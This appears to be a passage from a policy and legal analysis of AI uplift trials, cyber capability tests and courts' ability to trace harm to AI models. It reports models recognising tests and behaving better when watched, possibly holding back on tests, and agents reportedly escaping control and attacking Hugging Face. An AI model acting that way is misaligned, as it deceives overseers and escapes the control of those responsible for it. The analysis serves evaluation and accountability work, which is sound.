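| RAND, 2024 | Teams of three | A written attack plan | Plans about equally workable with and without AI | Few teams |
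| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | A written plan for acquiring a biological weapon, in up to two days | Average score 63% with Claude Opus 4, 25% without | 13 points either way on each score |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Eight sets of biology problems, taking up to 13 hours | About 17% correct with AI, 5% without | Odds ratio 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | Risk ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |

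According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the group with AI in Anthropic's trial used a version of Claude without safeguards, and the accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The review covered seven companies and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

The scores of 63% and 25% amount to an uplift of about 2.5 times. Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the added risk acceptable and that 5 times would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4 was therefore just within the acceptable range, but the groups were tiny. If each score was off by 13 points, the true uplift could have been as low as 1.3 times (50% against 38%) or more than six times (76% against 12%).

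Anthropic called its decision precautionary because it could no longer confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. These results could not have proved the model either dangerous or safe, so a regulator's decision would have depended on who bore the burden of proof.

The computer study found a clearer effect, but its headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the share of correct answers rose by less, a little more than threefold. AI made no difference on one of the eight sets of problems. The study was also only partly randomised, since ten participants alternated between working with AI and without it. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards, so the study provides some evidence about access as well as capability.

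Hong and colleagues ran the largest randomised laboratory trial so far. Participants had almost no laboratory experience and received safety training but no instruction in the techniques. They worked on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

The AI group did somewhat better on intermediate steps. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and 69% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

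So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't show that AI gave no uplift.

### Why plans and laboratory work give different answers

The written and practical results may be more consistent than they seem. The 2.5-fold uplift in Anthropic's trial falls just inside the interval for the core laboratory tasks. But there are reasons to expect AI to help more with written tasks than with laboratory work.

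Some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Benchmark questions don't test such skills. Ho and Berg (2025) discussed this problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, soon after the release of Claude Opus 4. Novices also have trouble recognising a wrong answer. In one laboratory task, people with AI asked for their materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

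The effect of AI also depends on who gets the help. Suppose 25 of 100 volunteers can write a good plan without AI and 63 can with it, but only six can do the laboratory work. If laboratory skill is unrelated to planning skill, about 1.5 volunteers would succeed at both without AI and 3.8 with it, the same 2.5-fold uplift as for the written plans. But if all six are among the 25 who can plan without AI, six would succeed with or without it, and there would be no uplift. A trial of written plans cannot distinguish these cases because it doesn't test laboratory skill.

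None of these trials included buying equipment, setting up a laboratory and keeping the work secret from start to finish. Hong and colleagues excluded the acquisition of materials and split the work into separate tasks. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### How long a trial stays valid

The laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the trial. An authority reading the results in December 2026 would have evidence about models more than a year old.

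The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has also had trouble keeping up with models' hacking abilities. It measures the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a person. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer models then beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, tasks would become almost three times as long at the slower rate and nearly six times as long at the faster one. AISI calls the measure an inexact predictor of performance, and models' abilities in biology may not follow the same trend.

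Uplift can also grow without a better model. Zhang and colleagues found that AI working alone often scored higher than novices working with it, so the novices were not using its full ability. People may use more of that ability after another year of using AI at work.

If a trial shows that a model helps novices do something dangerous, a later model probably will too, unless its developer improves the safeguards. A finding of no help is much weaker evidence about the next model. In AISI's early tests, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, and AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at such attacks. A later version of the same model completed the attack. An authority could reasonably let evidence that a model lacks an ability expire after a few months, although the laboratory work in the largest trial took eight weeks,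 not counting analysis of the results.

### The Zero Energy test

On December 1, 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that earlier in the year models could solve only a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy had stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in.

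The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, starting without a password for any of them. Without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

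The conditions made the network easier to attack than its design suggests. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network ran automated protection software, but nobody was watching it or responding to alarms.
- AISI had turned off some Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in setting up a router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that faced outwards.

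AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The test provides strong evidence about capability and part of the evidence about defences, but almost none about access and none about who would want to attack.

The number of runs can also give a false impression of certainty. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate on this network is above about 78%. But even a thousand runs would measure the rate only on this network. To estimate how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed against companies in general, AISI would need to test it on a sample of different networks that resemble real company networks.

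Irregular's test of GPT-6 Astra shows how much the choice of target matters. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Irregular and AISI may have meant different things by "hardened", and they may have given the model different amounts of time and money. An authority with only Irregular's report could have assumed a limit on the model's abilities that AISI's test later contradicted.

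Irregular also tested evasion, the ability to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Zero Energy had no human defenders to evade, so the large gap between the two models there might shrink in a network with an alert security team.

### What happens in real networks

Many companies don't have an alert security team. In a recent exercise, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had human experts attack two real organisations at the same time. Staff at one caught the first malicious program and took the affected machines off the network within 20 minutes. Nobody at the other responded, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). The attackers still eventually took control of the main Windows systems at both. The absence of defenders in Zero Energy is therefore a serious limitation for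 predicting attacks on companies with an alert security team, but a minor one for companies without one.

Real networks also have weaknesses that Zero Energy lacked, such as old equipment and employees who click on malicious links. In the American exercise, one way in was a web application that still had its default passwords. The simulation also left out cloud services, which most organisations use. The test does not show whether these differences would make a real attack easier or harder.

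Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has some evidence of what criminals actually do. In June 2026, the NCSC and its foreign allies warned that frontier AI could transform hacking within months. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by late September software makers had issued security fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

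The warning was right about the direction and roughly right about the timing. However, the attacks didn't depend on the abilities that AISI's hardest test measures. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that criminals were exploiting familiar weaknesses, using cheap open models or illegally resold access. AI let them attack faster, more cheaply and more persistently. The cost of using Heron to break into 100 poorly protected hospitals might therefore predict harm better than whether Heron can break into one well-protected network.

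The NCSC still took Zero Energy seriously. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, the agency says that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. That is a sensible use of a capability test, because a company can improve its defences without knowing exactly how likely an attack is.

### Models that recognise a test

Using tests to predict harm assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would correctly pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large international panel of experts, concluded that models had begun to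 distinguish tests from real use more often.

There is evidence that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained models to stop secretly breaking rules. In one model, the rate of such behaviour in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also recognised tests more often, and the researchers found that this recognition itself made them behave better. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

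If a model can recognise a test, that weakens evidence of safety more than evidence of danger. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, so it has that ability whether or not it recognised the simulation. If Heron failed to break in on the same test, its developer would have to consider whether it had held back, and if Heron behaved perfectly as an agent, whether it did so because it was being tested. Developers can make tests look more like ordinary work and compare the results with records of real use, but most of those records come after release.

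### How many flagged models are dangerous

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose an authority examines 100 models, of which five are dangerous, and its test is right 90% of the time for both dangerous and safe models. On average, the test flags 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so only about 32% of the flagged models are dangerous.

If 30 of the 100 models are dangerous, the same test flags 27 of them and seven of the 70 safe ones, so about 79% of flagged models are dangerous. The test is equally accurate in both cases, and the results differ only because the number of dangerous models differs. People who disagree about AI risk also disagree about that number.

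Models that pass are much more likely to be safe, but how much more likely also depends on how many of the 100 were dangerous to begin with. If five were, about 0.6% of the models that pass are dangerous. If 30 were, about 4.5% are.

A second test can help if its errors are independent of the first's. If the authority retested the 14 flagged models with such a test, about 81% of those flagged twice would be dangerous, compared with 5% of the models originally tested. But if both tests used the same unrealistic network, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the second would add little information.

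The 90% is also an assumption. To find out how often a test is right, somebody has to compare its results with what the models later did.

### Forecasts that somebody can check

Researchers could start comparing test results with later harm by registering forecasts before each release. They would publish the test results and the probability that a specific harm would occur by a set date. After that date, someone independent would check whether it had occurred.

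The Brier score is a common measure of forecasting accuracy. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gave an attack a 20% chance scores 0.64 if it happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, and a lower average is better. One group of forecasters could be shown a model's test results while a similar group saw only public information, such as the model's price and the abilities of earlier models. If the first group's forecasts were no more accurate over many releases, the test results would not be helping to predict harm.

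A few predictions have already been checked on a small scale. Before the laboratory trial in biology, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of novices with AI and 12% of those without it would finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, so they overestimated both the novices and the help from AI. The people who built Zero Energy underestimated AI. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". Both groups were predicting only test results, which should be easier than predicting harm.

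Many forecasts of harm are too vague to score. In November 2026, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The agency would have to specify how much AI an attack must involve, how serious it must be and who would decide before anyone could check this fairly. A licensing authority would also need forecasts about particular models, which the warning doesn't include.

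The worst harms are too rare for researchers to check directly whether tests before release predict them. If each of 100 models carried a one-in-1,000 chance a year of causing a disaster, researchers should expect one disaster in ten years. They would have to score forecasts of more common events, such as confirmed break-ins, and assume that whatever predicts those also predicts disasters. Gabriel Weil's formula for punitive damages relies on much the same assumption.

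Licensing would make the record harder to build, because an authority never finds out what a model it blocked would have done. Harm after release may show that an approval was a mistake, but a mistaken refusal looks the same as a correct one. Open models offer a partial check. In 2025 they lagged the best models by six to ten months in AISI's hacking tests, and AISI later measured a smaller gap, though it warned that open models might not match the most recent advances. If the authority refused Heron and an open model with similar abilities came out the next year, researchers could see whether attacks on hospitals rose. Criminals could use the open model with its safeguards removed, so a rise would not prove that refusing Heron had been right, but if attacks did not rise, that would be good evidence of a false alarm.

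## Can a court trace harm to an AI model?

Even if tests predicted how often models like Heron lead to attacks, the patient in the hospital would still have to prove that Heron contributed to one particular attack. Under strict liability, the patient wouldn't have to name a precaution the developer failed to take, but would still have to prove the cause. If courts can't usually trace an injury to a model, developers will pay for much less harm than they cause, and the threat of a lawsuit will do little to make them careful.

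### What would have happened without the model

Lawyers usually test for causation by asking whether the injury would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) contrasts this backward-looking test with a forward-looking test of whether the conduct made the injury more likely. A licensing authority needs to answer only the forward-looking question, but a court has to decide whether, more likely than not, a particular injury would not have happened without the model.

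An injury can have several but-for causes. The gang, a badly protected server and Heron may all have been necessary for the attack, so the developer can't avoid liability just by blaming the gang or the hospital. In California, where families have brought many of the lawsuits against AI companies, juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which normally leads to the same answer as the but-for test.

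In a negligence case, the court compares what happened with what would have happened if the developer had taken proper care, and Heron might still have existed then. Ben-Shahar gives the example of a stadium whose fence is nine feet high but should be ten. The owner is liable for damage from balls that cross between nine and ten feet. The owner's carelessness did not cause the damage from higher balls, because they would have cleared a ten-foot fence too.

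The same reasoning can defeat the patient's claim even if the developer was careless. Suppose identity checks on Heron's customers would have cost $500,000 and cut the chance of a $100 million attack from 5% to 4%. The checks would have reduced expected harm by $1 million, so leaving them out was negligent. But the patient still loses, because there is only a 20% chance that the checks would have prevented this attack.

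### When the risk has to double

Sometimes the evidence shows how a model affects attackers in general but not how it affected a particular gang. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they know that a chemical causes cancer but can't tell which patients would have fallen ill anyway. They use the relative risk (*RR*), the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. Under certain assumptions, the probability that the exposure caused a particular case is *1 − 1/RR*.

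Suppose 1,000 gangs try to break into hospitals. Without Heron, 2% succeed, which makes 20 attacks. With Heron, 3% succeed, which makes 30. Twenty of those 30 attacks would have happened anyway, and the other ten happened because of Heron. *RR* is 1.5, the probability of causation is 33%, and any one victim's claim fails. If Heron instead raises the success rate to 5%, there are 50 attacks, 30 of them because of Heron. The probability of causation is then 60%, and a claim can succeed. The threshold is an *RR* above 2, meaning that the model more than doubles the risk.

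Some US courts have used this rule. The *Daubert* case concerned children born with limb defects after their mothers took Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. When it returned to a federal appeals court in 1995, the judges looked for evidence that Bendectin more than doubled the risk of such defects. The families had none and lost. Other courts treat a doubled risk as useful evidence but don't require it.

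An uplift trial estimates *RR* by dividing the success rate of people with the model by the rate for people without it, so the patient may need the same experiment as a licensing authority. The biology trials would support opposite verdicts. Anthropic's 2.5-fold uplift on written plans implies a 60% probability of causation, while the estimate of 1.4 from the largest laboratory trial implies 29%, with an interval from zero to 62%.

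A small trial could leave both the developer and the patient without the evidence they need. In the invented hacking trial, four of 40 volunteers succeeded without Heron and eight of 40 with it. The developer could not use that result to show that the uplift was acceptably small. *RR* is exactly 2, which puts the probability that Heron made the difference at 50%, so the patient could not show that this was more likely than not. The 95% interval for *RR* runs from about 0.65 to 6.1, so a judge or an official could learn very little from the trial.

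Realistic success rates would make harm even harder to trace. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5%, researchers would need about 590 people in each group. To have the same chance of showing that the risk had more than doubled, they would need over 10,000 in each. A jury doesn't have to be 95% sure, so a plaintiff could try to win with a smaller study, but no injured patient could pay for one close to that size.

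### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the people with and without the model are otherwise alike. Researchers can make the two groups similar by assigning people at random. In records of real attacks, the groups may differ, because the most determined gangs may be the ones that choose Heron.

The formula also assumes that Heron never makes an attacker fail. Suppose Heron's bad advice ruins the plans of the 20 gangs that would have succeeded without it, while 30 other gangs succeed because of it. *RR* is still 1.5, but Heron made the difference in all 30 attacks. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl showed in 2000 that, if the two groups are comparable, the formula gives a minimum for the probability of causation. A result of 33% therefore doesn't prove that the model probably made no difference, but a plaintiff would still need other evidence to show that the probability is above 50%.

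A trial also measures only how often people succeed once they try, because the researchers tell everyone to try. Heron might lead more people to attempt an attack. Suppose 1,000 gangs would try without Heron and 2% would succeed, while 2,000 would try with it and 3% would succeed. There would be 60 attacks instead of 20, so Heron would be responsible for two thirds of them, although the trial would show an *RR* of only 1.5.

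The choice of comparison may matter most. In the five biology trials, the people without AI could search the internet, but a gang without Heron might use a rival's model. Suppose a gang has a 2% chance of success with only the internet, 4.5% with the rival model and 5% with Heron. Heron's probability of causation is 60% compared with the internet, but 10% compared with the rival model. Heron's developer would argue for the second comparison, and the rival's developer could make the same argument about Heron if the gang had used the rival model. An authority that cares about the effect of AI as a whole can reasonably compare Heron with the internet, but a court has to decide what this gang would have done without Heron.

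The average can also be wrong for a particular gang, because Heron may make no difference to expert hackers but be essential for beginners. A chat log in which the gang asks Heron to fix an exploit that has failed for three weeks would be much more useful to a jury than any average, so the formula matters mainly where such records are missing.

### Criminals in the chain

A but-for cause is not always enough for liability. In a Pennsylvania case from 1899, a tree fell on a speeding streetcar. At a lawful speed the car would have been somewhere else, yet the court did not treat the speeding as a legal cause of the accident. Ben-Shahar explains that speeding had not made a falling tree any more likely to hit the car. Courts generally limit liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct risky in the first place, which lawyers often call foreseeable harms.

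The hospital attack was a deliberate crime by a third party. Courts used to hold more readily that such a crime broke the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the victim's harm. They now usually allow a claim if the risk of such a crime is why the defendant should have taken care, as when a landlord leaves a front door lock broken. Heron's developer trained the model to refuse criminal requests because it expected criminals to make them. If the developer also published a report warning of attacks on hospitals, it could hardly argue that this one was unforeseeable.

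But it could say that it knew nothing about this gang. OpenAI makes that argument in a Florida lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss the case, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting. The dispute is partly about how specific the developer's knowledge must be. A developer might know that one user in a million is planning violence without being able to tell which one.

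Foreseeability also depends on the type of harm. Federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a lawsuit against OpenAI over a murder and suicide while related cases proceed in California's state courts. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, Seeborg reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that OpenAI may have known different things about self-harm and harm to others. A test report on one danger may therefore be of little use to a plaintiff suing over another.

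### What an expert may tell the jury

A patient who relies on relative risk needs an expert to explain it, and under *Daubert* a federal judge must first find the expert's method reliable. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies in which researchers injected infant mice with large doses. The Supreme Court allowed the trial judge to exclude their opinions, because a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion.

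An uplift trial leaves a similar gap. Its volunteers may be students working on harmless tasks, while the gang may have been hacking for years. Heron's developer could ask the judge to keep the trial from the jury for those reasons. Since December 2023, the federal rule on expert testimony has stated that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's standard. California's courts have their own rule, but their judges have also had to exclude speculative expert opinions since a 2012 case about a university's dental research contract.

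A licensing authority has more freedom, because these rules of evidence generally don't bind US agencies. Officials could give the study some weight, combine it with other tests and explain their conclusion. The study might therefore help keep Heron off the market even if it's too weak to be of use to the patient in court.

Experts also need the version of Heron that the gang used, so that they can test how it would have answered. Developers often change their models and withdraw old ones, and a lawsuit can take years, so the developer may no longer have that version.

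### Paying in proportion to probability

Under the "more likely than not" standard, a court awards either full compensation or none, so the developer may pay for far too little harm or too much. The table uses the 1,000 gangs from above to compare that standard with proportional liability. Under proportional liability, a court awards each victim their loss multiplied by the probability that the defendant caused it.

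| Success rate with Heron, compared with 2% without | Attacks | Attacks due to Heron | Payment under "more likely than not" | Payment under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | 10 | Nothing | One third of each loss, equal to 10 full losses |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 50 full losses | 60% of each loss, equal to 30 full losses |

If Heron raises the success rate to 3%, each victim can show only a 33% chance that Heron caused their harm, so every victim loses. The developer pays nothing for the ten attacks it caused, however many years this continues. Ben-Shahar notes that scholars call this the problem of "recurring misses". Under proportional liability, if the court's probabilities are right, the developer pays for exactly as much harm as it caused and so has the right incentive to prevent it.

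American courts have occasionally done something like this. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women sued over DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. Many companies had made it, and the women could not show whose product had harmed them. The California Supreme Court allowed them to recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market.

Market shares would be a worse guide for AI than for DES, because companies sold much the same DES, while AI models differ in what they can do and how often they refuse requests. Criminals may also prefer models that ordinary customers rarely use. A court could try to estimate the probability directly, but it would again have to rely on trials and forecasts.

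There are good arguments for the ordinary standard too. Ben-Shahar recounts David Kaye's example of a $100 loss that the defendant has a 40% chance of having caused. If the court awards nothing, as the ordinary standard requires, the average error is $40. If it awards $40, the award is $60 too low when the defendant caused the loss and $40 too high when it did not, for an average error of $48. The average error per case is therefore smaller under the ordinary standard, even though proportional liability deters better. Proportional liability would also bring more lawsuits, with more defendants in each, and courts would have to work out exact probabilities instead of just deciding whether the probability exceeds 50%.

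Whether a high threshold leads to better evidence depends on who can get that evidence. Saul Levmore argued that a high threshold gives plaintiffs a strong reason to investigate, because they get nothing if they fall short. That works badly if the developer has the logs. Ariel Porat and Alex Stein suggested making a party liable for uncertainty that it created or had the best chance of preventing. A developer that deleted Heron's logs after a week might then have to pay because nobody could tell what the gang had asked. This rule would encourage developers to keep records, but keeping every conversation for years would reduce users' privacy.

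### Three evidence records

The difficulty of proving causation depends heavily on which records survive. The table compares lawsuits over suicides, California's suit against OpenAI, and a hypothetical attack in which nobody knows which model the criminals used.

| | Chatbot suicide cases | California's suit against OpenAI | Attack with an unidentified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What survives | The conversations | Records of what the agents did | The hospital's own logs and some malicious code |
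| Main difficulty | Whether the person would have died anyway | Access to OpenAI's records, and whether its conduct broke the law | Whether the gang used AI, and whose |
| Status on December 5, 2026 | *Raine* is pending; *Garcia* settled | Filed on November 16 and pending | Hypothetical |

### The chatbot suicide cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His family sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* draws heavily on Adam's conversations with ChatGPT. In it, the family alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

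OpenAI relies on the same conversations, saying in its answer to the lawsuit that a full reading shows the death was "not caused by ChatGPT". Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the company, Adam told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it and had asked people for help but been ignored. The company also says ChatGPT directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that OpenAI also attributes the death to Adam's "misuse" of the product.

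The log records what ChatGPT wrote and when, but a court can't tell from it what Adam would have done without ChatGPT. Neither side's count resolves this. Harmful replies could have changed what he did even if ChatGPT also referred him to a crisis line a hundred times, and many of the 1,275 mentions could have been attempts to help.

Relative risk is not much use here either. Nobody could ethically assign teenagers at random to a chatbot that might harm them. Researchers could compare users with non-users, but distressed teenagers may turn to chatbots more often, so the two groups would differ from the start. Some of ChatGPT's many users would also die by suicide whatever it wrote, so a death that follows a conversation proves little by itself.

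A jury can still reach a verdict by reading the conversations in order and hearing from family and psychiatrists, much as it would in a case about bullying or careless medical treatment. Adam's earlier difficulties would not automatically defeat the claim, since an injury can have several causes and a defendant is ordinarily liable for the harm it causes even if the victim was already vulnerable. But US courts have traditionally held, with exceptions, that suicide breaks the chain of causation, which gives OpenAI another argument.

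Whether ChatGPT is a product affects what the family has to prove besides causation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines want the court to apply strict product liability because, they argue, ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Under California law, they can meet that test without showing a safer alternative design. If the court accepts their argument, causation will become a larger part of the dispute.

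OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so the stricter rules for products would not apply. The question is before Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court, who is handling 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). *Order Re* (2026), a court order on whether to coordinate the cases, lists *Raine* among them. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side.

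One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, his father says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. The family considers this evidence of how the chatbot influenced Mathias. But even a complete log doesn't help a family that can't see it, and The San Francisco Focal notes that Lebanese investigators examined Mathias's devices for three months without telling the family anything.

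*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised similar questions earlier. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI in 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead and treated the app as a product for some of them. For that ruling, the judge assumed Garcia's allegations were true and so did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death.

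No court will now decide causation in Garcia's case, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) compares a wave of litigation, including the cases Character.AI settled, to the early cases against tobacco companies. It also reports that courts have refused to let chatbot companies use Section 230, a US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Without that defence, companies have more reason to contest causation. Later plaintiffs can't use a settlement as proof that a chatbot caused a death, because it shows only that both sides preferred it to a trial.

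### California's suit against OpenAI

Causation is much simpler in the attorney general's lawsuit of November 16, 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and no outside criminal had asked them to, so nobody has to estimate whether a gang would have succeeded without help. If Hugging Face sued for its own losses, it could argue that the attack would not have happened without the agents, and the dispute would mostly be about which precautions OpenAI did not take.

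The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. If the state can prove that, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

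The state does not have to connect the attack to an injured person because it isn't seeking compensation for one. It accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, including deceptive promises about safety, and of creating a public nuisance. Boone (2026) explains in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the nuisance claim is based on the danger to critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. The attorney general wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. The nuisance claim is therefore largely about future risk, so the state may need some of the same evidence as a licensing authority.

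OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal, although courts can find a whole industry careless. The company also says it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

Records exist, but access to them is still in dispute. The complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give full details. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state as saying that the response to its subpoenas included "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. These are allegations, and the case is less than three weeks old. But if a state with subpoena powers has trouble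 getting the records, an injured patient is unlikely to find it easier.

### An attack with an unidentified model

Suppose another gang attacks the hospital and the police never find the attackers. Investigators recover malicious code that an AI model appears to have written, but they can't tell which model. The gang might have used Heron, a rival service or an open model running on its own computer, which would leave no log with any company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found criminals using cheap open models and illegally resold access. With resold access, even a developer with complete records might not know who its real user was.

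A patient who sued Heron's developer would have to show that the gang used AI, that the AI was Heron and that the injury would not have happened without Heron. Suppose the chances are 90%, 60% and 60%, each assuming that the previous step is true. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that Heron caused the injury is the product of the three chances, about 32%, so the patient should lose.

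Judges may also distrust an argument based only on numbers. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a driver off the road at night. One company had the licence to run buses on that street, which made it the likely owner, but Massachusetts's highest court held that this was not enough to send the case to a jury. A patient whose only evidence was that Heron had 60% of the market would have the same problem.

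Courts have a few ways to help a plaintiff who can't prove which defendant caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and one of them hit a third man. Nobody could tell whose shot it was, so the California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the shot wasn't his. But both hunters were careless and in court. Few courts would apply that rule to ten AI companies when most of them had nothing to do with the attack and an eleventh model may have no company behind it.

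The gang might also have used several models together. Ben-Shahar gives the example of two fires, one with a 10% chance of destroying a field and the other with a 20% chance, that have a 50% chance together. Economists have proposed several ways to divide responsibility for the extra risk but have not found one that follows from logic alone. If Heron found the flaw and an open model wrote the code to exploit it, a court would have to choose how to divide responsibility before it could make Heron's developer pay a share.

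### The EU's new rules on proof

The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive to make these cases easier for injured people. The new version expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but it covers only products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software and requires the claimant to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. If Heron went on sale in November 2026, the patient would normally have to use the old rules, unless a later update changed the model so much that it counted as a new product.

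Under the new directive the claimant still has to prove all three, but can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence after presenting enough facts to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

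A court also presumes causation if the claimant shows that the product was defective and that the damage is typical of that defect. In technically complex cases, the presumption of a defect extends to causation if proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, and the claimant has to show only that the causal link is "likely". The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

For the hospital patient, disclosure would probably help most. If seized laptops suggested that the gang had used Heron, the patient could ask for the gang's conversations and the results of Heron's safeguard tests. The gang's crime would not reduce the developer's liability, because the directive doesn't allow a reduction for a third party's contribution to the damage. The patient would still have to show that Heron's safeguards fell short of the safety people are entitled to expect, or that a presumption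 applied.

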